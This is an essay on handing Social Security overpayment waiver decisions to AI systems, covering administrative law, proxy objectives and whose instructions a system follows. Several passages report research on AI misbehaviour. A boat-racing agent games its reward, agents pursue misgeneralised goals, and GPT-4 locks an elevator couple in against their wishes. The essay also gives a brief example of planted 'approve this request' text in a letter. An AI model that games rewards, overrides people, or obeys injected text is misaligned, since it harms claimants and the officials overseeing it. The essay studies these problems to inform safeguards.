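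Much of the work is finding facts. Under the Social Security Administration's *§ 404.508. Defeat the purpose of Title II*, recovery defeats the purpose of the benefits if it takes income that someone needs for ordinary living expenses, such as food, rent, insurance and taxes. An official collects bills and bank statements and compares income with expenses. A system could read these documents and report the totals, which anyone could check against the same documents. But no document records whether the widow would have chosen the private school anyway, so an official has to decide whether to believe her.

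The Social Security Administration (2025) tells staff that they can't approve a waiver under this test if the claimant has neither sent the documents within 30 days nor asked for more time. They must instead refer the request to an independent decision-maker, who reviews the file and holds a personal conference. The agency therefore already has a person decide the cases that a document-reading system would probably handle worst.

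Someone then has to apply the standard to the facts, for example by judging whether the school fees left the widow worse off within the meaning of the regulation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to delegate this kind of judgement in unemployment appeals. A system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the decision. Nevada aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, but in five minutes a referee can do little more than check that the recommendation looks sensible.

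In the western states covered by the *Quinlivan* ruling, the official must also weigh competing aims. The Social Security Administration does not say how much each fact about the claimant should count, and the public has an interest in getting its money back. Two honest officials could agree on all the facts about a man with a small pension and a paid-off house and still disagree about whether he should repay the money. If a system does the weighing, it determines how much hardship the government will accept to recover a given amount of money.

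Gary Quinlivan's case shows why officials sometimes need to make exceptions. The regulation required him to have changed his position because of the overpayment, and he arguably had not, since he spent the money knowing that the agency wanted it back. In *Quinlivan v. Sullivan* (1990), the Ninth Circuit still thought it unfair to make him repay the $4,601.40. He could get state welfare only by running down his savings, and the agency had taken five years to reach its first decision on his request. The regulation's drafters had probably not imagined that one government office would require a man to spend money that another was trying to collect. The court broadened the test, but an official who wanted to help him under the old one would have needed to make an exception. A system trained on past waivers would have seen few cases like his, or none, so its performance on ordinary files would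 be weak evidence of how it would treat him.

Finally, somebody sets policy. According to *Overpayment Waiver Requests Processed by Field Offices* (2015), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, staff waived debts of $1,000 or less on request, without investigating, unless something suggested that the debtor was at fault. A system could propose a different threshold, or in effect create one without being asked.

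Policy is also hard to separate from the other kinds of judgement. When a single system applies an open-ended standard, its leanings affect every file, so delegating the standard also delegates some policy.

### The case for delegating

The best argument for delegating is how inconsistently officials seem to decide now. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that 833 field offices with at least 100 waiver requests each approved between 19% and 100% of them in fiscal years 2012 and 2013. The requests concerned retirement, survivors' and disability insurance, and the offices approved 69% overall. One office in the San Francisco region approved 99% and another 19%, though both were in the territory where the broad test of fairness applies. Small debts don't explain the gap, since the rates are still about 99% and 17% after excluding waivers that staff granted without investigation. The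 auditors did not compare like cases, so the merits of the claims may have differed, but it is hard to believe they differed that much.

Record-keeping was also poor. In a sample from the three most generous offices, 63% of the waivers lacked some of the required documents. An older audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General estimated that, in one set of waivers from 1996 and 1997, staff had wrongly granted 8.7% and had granted another 50.2% without adequate support. The audit linked the errors to the "complexity and subjectivity" of the process.

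Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, regards keeping frontline officials consistent with policy and with each other as the critical internal problem of bureaucracies. The usual remedy is a rule, but rules are crude. In 1960 the Federal Aviation Administration barred airlines from using pilots aged 60 or over because the risk of a heart attack rises with age, even though many older pilots were at lower risk than many younger ones. A learning system could consider far more factors and apply them in the same way everywhere. If that worked, an agency would no longer have to choose between a crude rule and inconsistent officials.

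Legislatures have also long delegated power to expert agencies that they don't fully understand and whose aims drift, and government continues to function. Coglianese thinks that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than officials are, though he worries that an automated state would lack empathy.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to using human failings as an argument for machine decisions. They think such arguments overlook the emotional and moral side of deciding about people. A system could make all the offices agree on an approval rate of 19% or of 100%, and the audit doesn't show which is closer to right. A cheaper remedy for some of the inconsistency is to regularly analyse approval rates and review the offices that stand out, as the Inspector General recommended and the agency agreed to do. The agency had rejected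 a similar recommendation in 2012, saying it lacked the resources.

### How far a learning system resembles an agency

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, develops the comparison with agencies. The paper is about using AI to help govern AI, but the problem is much the same for other public powers. Administrative law gives legislatures and courts some control over agencies that know more than they do, and Caputo draws five lessons from how it does so:

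- Grants of power should be limited. Congress must give an agency a principle to follow and must be extremely explicit about questions of major significance. A waiver official could likewise delegate the totalling of living expenses and not "waivers".
- Some questions may have to stay with people, or at least under close human direction. Caputo suggests the thresholds for critical AI risks and the military use of autonomous AI.
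- Required process can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge who can't tell whether an agency's science is right can still check that it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons.
- The public should take part. Agencies must invite comments on proposed rules, and the people affected often know things that the agency doesn't.
- Relying on someone else's expertise is not always a mistake. Congress would stop being a representative legislature if it tried to do all of the agencies' work itself.

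In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system researches and proposes the threshold at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it. In another, a system decides where a company should concentrate its limited safety testing, but it must explain the allocation, and a person must approve large changes to it. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and leaves the actual decision rules to later work.

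The comparison with agencies shows that supervisors can control a delegate who knows more than they do. It gives less reason for confidence in learning systems, because much of that control depends on agency staff being human.

Officials who take bribes or ignore the law risk dismissal, prosecution and disgrace, and that risk deters many who would never have been caught. An agency can retrain or withdraw a system, but that only corrects a fault after somebody has found it, and nobody should count on the threat of withdrawal to prevent faults. Sanctions can still deter the vendor and the officials who chose the system, so a legislature that wants deterrence has to target them.

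Officials also take oaths, which give them a duty to the law that is separate from their duty to their boss. Some resign or report wrongdoing when the two conflict. A developer can train a model to refuse unlawful instructions, but the model then refuses according to the developer's idea of what is unlawful.

An agency that replaces its officials with copies of one system loses the variation between them. Suppose that 5% of officials wrongly believe that signing a lease can never count as a change for the worse. About 5% of tenants with good claims will lose, and those officials' refusals will look odd beside their colleagues' decisions. If there is instead a 5% chance that a single system, used everywhere, has learned the same mistake, the expected number of wrong refusals is the same. But there is a 95% chance that no tenant loses for this reason and a 5% chance that every tenant with a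 good claim does. The Inspector General found suspicious offices by comparing them with the others, and that method would find nothing if every office made the same mistake. Copies are easier to correct once the agency notices a bias because, as Huq (2020) observes in *A Right to a Human Decision*, an agency can reduce a tool's bias centrally but has to correct its officials one at a time.

Agencies' slowness also limits the harm they do, though people rarely count it as a safeguard. The Social Security Administration took two years to process about 325,000 of these waiver requests. A field office that adopts a bad idea may harm a few hundred people before a hearing exposes it, but a system could probably apply the same idea to the national backlog in days. An agency can deliberately slow the system down, but then it loses part of the benefit it bought the system for.

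In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them. Caputo says it did so because deference had left agencies with too much autonomy and too little oversight. For similar reasons, a system should not make the final decision about which files fall within its own authority.

### Objections that hold even for an accurate system

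Even if testing removed these worries and a system decided waiver requests more accurately than officials do, some people would object to letting it decide.

#### Treating people as individuals

Bell argues that government, under administrative law, judges people individually by criteria announced beforehand, and that it should reward or punish conduct rather than traits. He imagines an algorithm that finds a link between truck accidents and drivers' credit scores, genetic markers and family history of alcohol abuse. An agency that licensed drivers on this basis might prevent some crashes. But it would also put careful drivers out of work for reasons unrelated to their driving, and others would try to improve their credit scores instead of their driving.

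He also cites a case in which the Supreme Court rebuked the National Labor Relations Board. The board's announced rule let an employer question a union's support if it had a "reasonable doubt" that most workers still backed the union. In practice, the board made employers prove that the union had lost its majority. Bell thinks a learning system routinely does the same thing, because it forms a standard that differs from the announced one and applies it consistently without anyone seeing it.

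Huq replies that officials generalise too, and that nothing prevents an agency from giving a machine individual evidence. This reply is stronger now than when he made it, because a language model can read the widow's own letter. But Huq accepts that statistical evidence is weaker for some questions about the past. If a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, its owner can reasonably guess that it was blue last night. A friend who walked past and saw a blue screen has a different kind of evidence. If the screen was not in fact blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation, such as poor eyesight. Huq thinks this difference matters little for most government uses of machine learning, because they are predictions.

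Waivers are different, because fault and reliance are facts about the past. If a widow did not rely on her benefits, it doesn't matter how many others in her position did. So the objection rules out a system that refuses a claimant because of how similar claimants behaved, but not one that reads her evidence. An official often can't tell which of these a system is doing.

#### The right to a human decision

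Some lawyers think people are entitled to have a human make decisions about them. They could point to the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none supports a general right. In Taylor's case, he would ask whether the system was flawed, not just whether it made an error, since criminal courts also convict some innocent people. He thinks reviewing each decision by hand may add errors and officials' time would be better spent auditing the system. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine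 decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Insisting on human decisions can also make results worse. Flint, Michigan, had a tool that predicted very well which water pipes were defective. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose, and workers found far fewer defective pipes.

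*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) also concludes that this right has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to protect people's agency by other means, because having a human in the loop is no longer enough.

Huq is persuasive about pipes because a crew can dig one up and check the answer. But he excludes decisions with an ethical component, which he thinks machines can't make now or in the foreseeable future. Waiver decisions have such a component. The judges in *Quinlivan* noted that another federal appeals court had held that "equity and good conscience" requires the decision-maker to draw on precepts of justice and morality. Today's language models can discuss morality fluently, unlike the predictive tools Huq was writing about, but an agency could calibrate them only against the past decisions of its own officials, who approved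 anywhere from 19% to 100% of requests. So even Huq, a leading sceptic of the right to a human decision, gives a good reason to keep the "equity and good conscience" part of the waiver power with people.

#### Legitimacy

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) opens with Arkansas, which in 2016 stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the algorithm worked and often lacked the expertise to detect the errors that the claimants had uncovered.

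An accurate system wouldn't have cut his care, so the example doesn't quite prove the objection. But those officials couldn't have explained a correct result either. Agency staff who stop judging cases also gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice when the system goes wrong.

The best reply is that expertise is only one source of legitimacy, and perhaps not the main one. Stone and Mittelstadt complain in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness or efficiency. They look instead to consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. On that view, an open vote in the legislature could do more for an automated system's legitimacy than any number of experts, though it would not restore the lost knowledge. Calo and Citron recommend that agencies adopt the technology when it adds to the expertise and flexibility that justify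 having agencies. By their test, Arkansas should have kept its nurses, but a tool that helped the Inspector General spot odd patterns of waivers would be welcome.

#### Responsibility for coercion

If the agency refuses a waiver, it can take the money out of the widow's monthly benefit or her tax refund. When a government wrongly uses force or takes property, somebody ought to answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that there may be nobody with enough control over what a learning machine does to be fairly blamed for it.

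An official who puts an unpredictable system in charge is responsible for having done so, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for its bite. That is enough to settle compensation and most kinds of blame. But although the agency could tell the widow who had chosen the system, it could not name anyone who had considered whether she herself should pay. Many people would accept that for a debt of $200, but most would object strongly if the decision were about imprisonment. Huq, despite his doubts, allows that there might be a duty to keep a person involved in lethal drone strikes, if this restrained their use without seriously harming the war effort.

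### Rules for reserving decisions

Officials could use several rules to decide what to keep, and each gives a different answer for waivers.

The simplest rule is to reserve high-stakes decisions for people. The $1,000 threshold is one such rule, and anyone can apply it. But the size of a debt is a poor measure of the harm in collecting it. Quinlivan was living on $314 a month when his waiver was being decided, so a debt of $900 would have been nearly three months' income. Small mistakes also add up across many files, and a threshold for individual cases doesn't account for their total harm.

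A rule that reserves hard-to-reverse decisions for people works only if officials consider what the affected person can actually undo. Once the agency waives a debt it can never collect it, whereas a claimant can appeal against a refusal. Taken literally, the rule would therefore keep grants with people and let a system issue the refusals, even though a mistaken refusal can do more harm. A mistaken grant costs the Treasury a limited sum, while a claimant who loses her flat because she repaid money she did not owe may not get the flat back when she wins her appeal two years later.

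A third approach is to reserve for people the decisions that depend on resolving a conflict of values. An official would still weigh hardship against public money and decide most exceptions, but would delegate adding up expenses. Value conflicts are sometimes hard to recognise, because they can arise in a task that seems factual. If a system summarises the widow's letter and leaves out her reasons for choosing the school, it has already influenced the decision in her case. One check would be to have several officials decide the same files separately. If they agree on the facts but reach different results, they probably disagree about values.

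The State Department's decision to keep foreign policy choices away from AI agents draws the line by democratic importance. Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, said in April 2026 that agents might still stress-test policies, FedScoop reported. The department is also considering using agents to help move thousands of diplomats, along with their children and pets, every two or three years. Voters can understand such a line, and it keeps elected leaders answerable for the choices voters care about most. But it sorts decisions by subject, not by how much they affect the people involved. Few voters will care where a diplomat's disabled child can go to school, though that decision may matter more to the family than most foreign policy does. An agent that stress-tests policies could also influence foreign policy choices if officials drop the options it rates badly. Ritualo said the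 department wanted to be able to monitor what decisions an agent makes and why, which would help if officials also looked at the discarded options.

The best starting rule is probably to keep a judgement with people when it involves a conflict of values. Limits based on high stakes or irreversibility guard against errors, so officials can relax them as systems improve and appeals get faster. But greater accuracy doesn't help when people disagree about what the right answer would be, or when voters expect someone they can remove to make the choice.

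For waivers, a system could gather the papers, total the expenses, flag missing documents and look for offices with odd approval rates. It could also suggest how the standard applies to an ordinary claim of reliance, as long as an official has time to read the file and disagree. Officials would still do the broad weighing of fairness in the western states and decide any exceptions, as well as refusals that could make someone lose her home. The Commissioner would still set policy, including the threshold for small debts. If the system does all the sorting, it may treat an unusual claimant like Quinlivan as an ordinary debtor, so claimants need a way to reach an official that the system cannot block.

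## Turning a statutory purpose into an objective

Suppose the agency lets a system recommend outcomes for ordinary waiver claims. Someone must then give the system an objective, the goal that developers train it or officials instruct it to achieve. The natural choice is the statute's purpose, which is to spare people who are without fault from repayments that would be unfair or would defeat the point of their benefits. But training requires a score for every output, and the statute provides no numerical scale for "equity and good conscience".

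### Statutes as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, liken a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training, to a contract with a worker. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would state the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. People fail to imagine some situations, and thinking through all the others would take too much effort. Some of what they care about is impossible to describe precisely or to prove in court. They also leave some gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or trusting a court to fill them. Designers of reward functions face much the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

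The waiver statute has both kinds of gap. Its drafters probably did not imagine a case like Gary Quinlivan's. They also left "equity and good conscience" for the agency and the courts to interpret. If a developer had used the agency's reading as a training target in 1989, that target would have been wrong for Oregon a year later, when the Ninth Circuit adopted its broader test of fairness.

Legislators may not have shared a single purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that ambiguous drafting helps a bill pass because each side can vote for the meaning it prefers. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's view that regulating the future is hard because lawmakers are relatively ignorant of future facts and their aims are relatively indeterminate. More data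 can reduce that ignorance, but it can't determine an aim that Congress never settled.

Human workers cope well with incomplete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that other people would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Adding a penalty for breakages doesn't fully solve the problem, because the boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and speed could then matter more than the vase. They conclude that a robot must be able to predict what the community around it would condemn, as the worker does.

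This argument predates today's language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about law and manners and would very likely advise going around the vase. They can supply many implied terms that the robot could not. But while people broadly agree about vases, the agency and a federal court disagreed about whether a claimant's poverty should count. Even if a model has been trained on both views, somebody still has to tell it which one to apply.

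### A poor proxy

Nobody can score fairness directly, so developers usually score a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

A proxy can also fail when the system predicts it accurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial tool that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, but the tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It predicted costs accurately, and race was not among its inputs. However, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access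 to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84%, an effect that more accurate cost predictions would not have had.

In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, the tax administration used the risk that an application was incorrect as a proxy for wrongdoing. From 2013, a learning model trained on earlier applications scored benefit applications by this risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An application can be incorrect because a parent misunderstood a form, so resemblance to past incorrect applications is weak evidence of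 fraud, and foreign nationality is no evidence of it. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax administration.

The model caused only part of the disaster. It selected whom to check, but officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit over small shortfalls in their records, and for years the courts agreed. That reading made each bad selection far more expensive for the family. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

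An agency that trained a system on waivers could choose from several proxies. Agreement with past decisions is easy to measure, but local offices have decided these requests very inconsistently. The rate at which appeals overturn the system's recommendations relies on a higher authority, but it counts a refusal as correct if the claimant never appeals, and people who are ill, poor or bad at paperwork may be the least likely to appeal. The hospitals Obermeyer studied made a similar mistake when they treated low spending as a sign of low need.

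Speed is also easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economists' work on jobs that combine measurable and unmeasurable tasks. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. By the same reasoning, an agency might leave processing time out of a system's objective even if its data on processing time is perfect, because a system can save time by giving less weight to a difficult letter.

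The law uses proxies too, such as comparing a claimant's income with ordinary living expenses. But the agency published that test, and claimants can argue in court that it doesn't serve the statute's purpose. A proxy inside a vendor's training process gets no such scrutiny unless the agency insists on seeing it.

### A written principle that leaves the choice open

Developers of language models also write down what they want. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices become training data. An agency does something similar when it instructs a trained model to be fair to claimants and careful with public money. Such principles are easier to inspect than a numerical score, but someone still has to choose between them when they conflict.

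Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much choice is left. They took 21 principles from an Anthropic project on public input, including "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". They applied these to two datasets in which people had picked the better of two chatbot replies: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with 2,354 test comparisons, and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 16,422. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged each principle separately and scored it +1 if it favoured one reply, −1 if it favoured the other and 0 if it favoured neither. Every pair of replies then falls into one of three groups:

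- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other. If someone needs an emergency number, "911" beats advice to call the emergency number.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different replies, so their scores multiply to −1. Advice to take an aspirin may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" better respects a principle of referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** every principle scores 0, so an annotator can choose either reply for any reason or none.

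Principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. The rate is probably much higher for waivers, because in nearly every contested request the claimant's hardship conflicts with the public's interest in its money.

Human annotators also went against the principles when these agreed with each other, in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14% to 20% in the other, depending on whether the question was about safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats it as misreading or ignoring the text. Both descriptions seem harsh, because the annotators had not been working from these 21 principles. Some may have had good reasons that were not on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle required. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it opposed the consensus in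 under 1% of cases, but this mostly shows that it agreed with its own earlier judgments.

They then looked at which principle won when two conflicted, and used the results to rank each annotator's priorities, much as chess ratings rank players by their games. To compare two rankings, they calculated the share of pairs of principles that the rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed ones 100%, and unrelated ones about 50% on average.

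| Compared with human priorities | Anthropic's dataset | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after training with a reward model | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after training with a reward model | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models, which predict people's preferences and score a language model's answers during training, tracked human priorities fairly well, but the language models trained on their scores did not. Training had barely changed the language models, since on Anthropic's dataset Llama-3 had started at 69.0% and Mistral at 39.1%. Some of this gap may come from the method of measurement, because Buyl and colleagues asked the language models which reply was better, whereas training had rewarded the replies the models wrote. Even so, an agency shouldn't accept a vendor's evidence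 about a reward model as evidence about the system that will read claimants' letters.

The language models in this study are old. Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B were small even in 2025, and developers have since replaced GPT-4o and the other commercial models that Buyl and colleagues tested. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) is the closest later check, though not a direct replication. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to twelve models from four companies. Nine of these models were newer than any that Buyl and colleagues had tested. The models' answers diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases. This rate can't be compared with the 15–20% in Buyl and colleagues' data, because Zhang, Sleight and colleagues designed their requests to create conflict.

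Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but in 5.1% of requests where they strongly disagreed with one another. Some of these failures came from contradictions in the document, so no answer could have satisfied all of it. The three AI models that judged compliance agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the same words differently. So the difficulty that Buyl and colleagues found persisted with newer models and a much longer text.

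### A goal learned from a coincidence

A system can also go wrong when the objective is right and every piece of feedback is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is named for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal nobody intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game where an agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was usually at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end.

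Shah and colleagues found the same failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. It trained alongside an expert that always knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that partner and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Following the wrong partner was worse, because an agent that does nothing would usually score about zero.

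The same thing could happen with waivers. In an invented example, an agency trains a system on 1,000 past cases in which half the claimants were in real hardship and officials decided every case correctly. Claimants in hardship had usually found a representative, such as a legal aid lawyer, and the others usually hadn't, so whether a claimant had a representative matched whether they were in hardship in 900 cases. Then the agency introduces a form that offers everyone a free representative, and 80% of claimants accept, whether or not they are in hardship.

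| Invented cases | Old form: represented | Old form: unrepresented | New form: represented | New form: unrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In real hardship | 450 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
| Not in hardship | 50 | 450 | 400 | 100 |

If the system has learned "represented" and recommends a waiver whenever someone has a representative, it is right in 900 of the old cases, or 90%. In the next 1,000 cases, it is right only about the 400 represented people in hardship and the 100 unrepresented people who are not in hardship, so its score falls to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The score would also be 50% if the new form had instead discouraged people from having a representative and only 20% had one. But the system would then refuse 400 people in hardship instead of 100, so the overall score doesn't show who the mistakes harm.

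Training can produce a system that only checks for a representative, even though one that had learned to recognise hardship would have scored 100% on the old cases. Checking for a representative is much easier than making sense of bank statements, and only 100 of the 1,000 cases penalise this shortcut. Shah and colleagues observed something similar in a simple game where an agent collects apples and uses shields against monsters. Monsters were nearly always present in short training rounds, so the agent learned to value shields too highly and went on collecting them after it had destroyed the monsters. Its training did contain the information it needed, because shields never earned a reward and the agent sometimes ate apples, which did.

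Adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because "represented" would still score 90% on 10,000 old files with the same pattern. In two of the games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), every training method did well on levels where the true goal and the proxy led to the same behaviour, so success on those levels could not show which one an agent had learned. The agency needs cases in which hardship and representation do not coincide, and testers can look for these before the system has any power. When Shah and colleagues lengthened the training rounds so that the agent also met situations without monsters, the problem disappeared.

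Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could assess hardship with a little tuning. If it can't make sense of bank statements at all, the agency needs a more capable system. Varied examples help when the system can assess hardship but is using that ability for the wrong goal.

### Choices for the drafter

The person who writes the objective can rank the principles, as the US Constitution does by putting federal law above conflicting state law. Ranking works only if the principles are clear. He and colleagues describe a dialogue in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put preventing harm to people above obeying them. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a reported lockdown against a deadly virus, and GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety. It followed the ranking but had been given no definition of harm.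 Strict ranking also ignores degree. If avoiding hardship always outranked recovering money, the agency would have to cancel a very large debt to prevent a slight hardship. The annotators whom Buyl and colleagues studied gave no principle absolute priority. A drafter should probably rank principles only where the law already does. For example, once an official finds that the statutory conditions for a waiver are met, the public's interest in the money can't override them.

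Decided cases can show how much weight to give each consideration, and the agency's regulation already uses examples, such as the widow's, in this way. But *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that several unrelated or even conflicting reasons can explain the same choice between two answers, so a result alone doesn't reveal the reason for it. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic with unknown quantities, and every example had exactly two unknowns. When the model was then asked to add 6 and 2, it first asked what 6 was. An agency that puts ten example decisions in its instructions could get similarly odd results. It should state the reason for each decision and include pairs that differ in a single fact, such as two people in the same hardship, only one of whom has a representative. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that existing training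 data contain too few real conflicts, and recommends adding cases that label the conflict and include the justification.

Hard constraints suit requirements that must not be traded off against other goals. Whatever the model recommends, the software around it can block any refusal that no official has signed, or stop recovery while a request is pending. This makes hard constraints the most dependable of these tools, but only for requirements that ordinary software can check. A model has to interpret "Never treat a claimant unfairly" like any other principle, even though it is worded as a constraint. Removing forbidden information also doesn't reliably prevent discrimination, since the hospital tool disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

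For the remaining conflicts, the drafter can tell the system to refer the file to an official. Unlike with a system that asks when it is unsure, the drafter specifies what triggers the referral. One option, borrowed from Buyl and colleagues, is to assess the file under each principle separately and refer it if two principles favour different outcomes or none applies. Another is to run several different models and refer the files on which they disagree, since Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement often indicated a problem in the written principles. If all the models had learned "represented" as a shortcut, neither trigger would catch it. The system might also refer most contested waiver files, so the agency would save little time on the judgement itself.

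Those referrals would still help the drafter. He et al. tested rewriting ambiguous rules and instructing judges on how to interpret them, using 5,000 real chatbot scenarios. Both remedies significantly increased agreement within a panel of judges. But judges can agree on a bad reading, and Congress may have left an ambiguity so that officials could make the choice. If the same conflict keeps reaching officials, the agency can settle it in a published regulation, which claimants can challenge, before changing the system's instructions.

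## Deciding whom the system obeys and when it must ask

However well the objective is written, officials will keep giving the system instructions, and some of these will conflict with the objective or with each other. Suppose the manager of a field office wants her backlog gone by Friday and tells the system to recommend refusal whenever a waiver letter is hard to follow. A system that does this quickly and consistently is well aligned with the manager, but the refusals would be unlawful because Congress told the agency to consider claimants' linguistic limitations. Alignment with the user may be enough when a private person is planning a holiday, but an official has only the powers that the statute gave her, and a system that serves her wishes can lead her to exceed them.

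### Four possible loyalties

The system could obey the official using it, the head of government, the statute or the developer that trained it. Its decision in a single case can depend on which of these it obeys.

The widow in Ohio who put her daughter in private school wrote a muddled letter, so a system that obeys the manager recommends refusal. A system that obeys the president might also refuse if he campaigned on recovering public money, or grant the waiver if he promised to protect pensioners. A system that obeys the statute checks whether she was at fault and what she gave up because of the payments, and ignores the deadline and the campaign. The developer's rules probably don't cover school fees, though they might stop the system from searching her social media for signs of wealth.

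A rented model comes with part of the ranking built in. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from a business or agency that builds on the model, then requests from the person typing. Text inside a document has no authority by default, so the widow can't get approval by adding "approve this request" to her letter. This ranking rightly places the manager below her own agency, but it also places a private company above both. The agency still has to write the waiver statute into its instructions.

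### Loyalty to the head of government

An American president has formal authority over most federal officials but little practical control of them. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could close this gap. Nearly three million people work in the executive branch, and career officials can delay an order, misread it, quietly resist it or never hear of it. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders as president and nothing would happen.

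Even a diligent president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Rozenshtein describes how a White House could apply the president's priorities to many more by training a model on his speeches, executive orders and social media posts. The White House would route memos and recommendations from across the government through the model to check that they matched his priorities. Staff would regularly show him a sample of the model's decisions and feed his corrections back into it. He would then have an "opinion" on every wetlands permit and organic label. Rozenshtein thinks that current constitutional doctrine would allow this and that today's technology is nearly good enough.

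In an interview with Rozenshtein, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's preferences so well. He cited a second American strike on a suspected drug boat off Venezuela, which Donald Trump had said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would "absolutely" have ordered it. If a specialist in presidential power can disagree with the president about what he wanted, a model's prediction might well differ from the president's account too. Rozenshtein replied that the system only has to follow the president better than his present subordinates do, and that even a 10% increase in a president's power would matter a great deal.

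He also conceded that the model would be least useful for famous decisions near the top and most useful in remote parts of the bureaucracy, where nobody close to the president is watching. His example is a model that scores every asylum application, which a White House could tune towards refusing everyone or admitting far more people. Waiver requests are similar, since there are many of them and few people outside the agency notice the outcomes.

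#### The democratic case for control

Friction in the bureaucracy also frustrates voters. If a president won an election by promising to go easier on pensioners who owe money, he could fairly complain that unelected staff in field offices kept approving only 19% of requests. Before she joined the Supreme Court, Elena Kagan argued in "Presidential Administration" (2001) that presidential direction makes agencies both more effective and more accountable. The Court has stressed that the whole nation elects only the president and vice president. When Goldsmith spoke to Rozenshtein, the Court was considering whether Congress could protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. It has since ruled in *Slaughter*, and an October episode of the podcast Executive Functions (2026) discusses the ruling's dangers for the civil service and its unexplained exception for the Federal Reserve.

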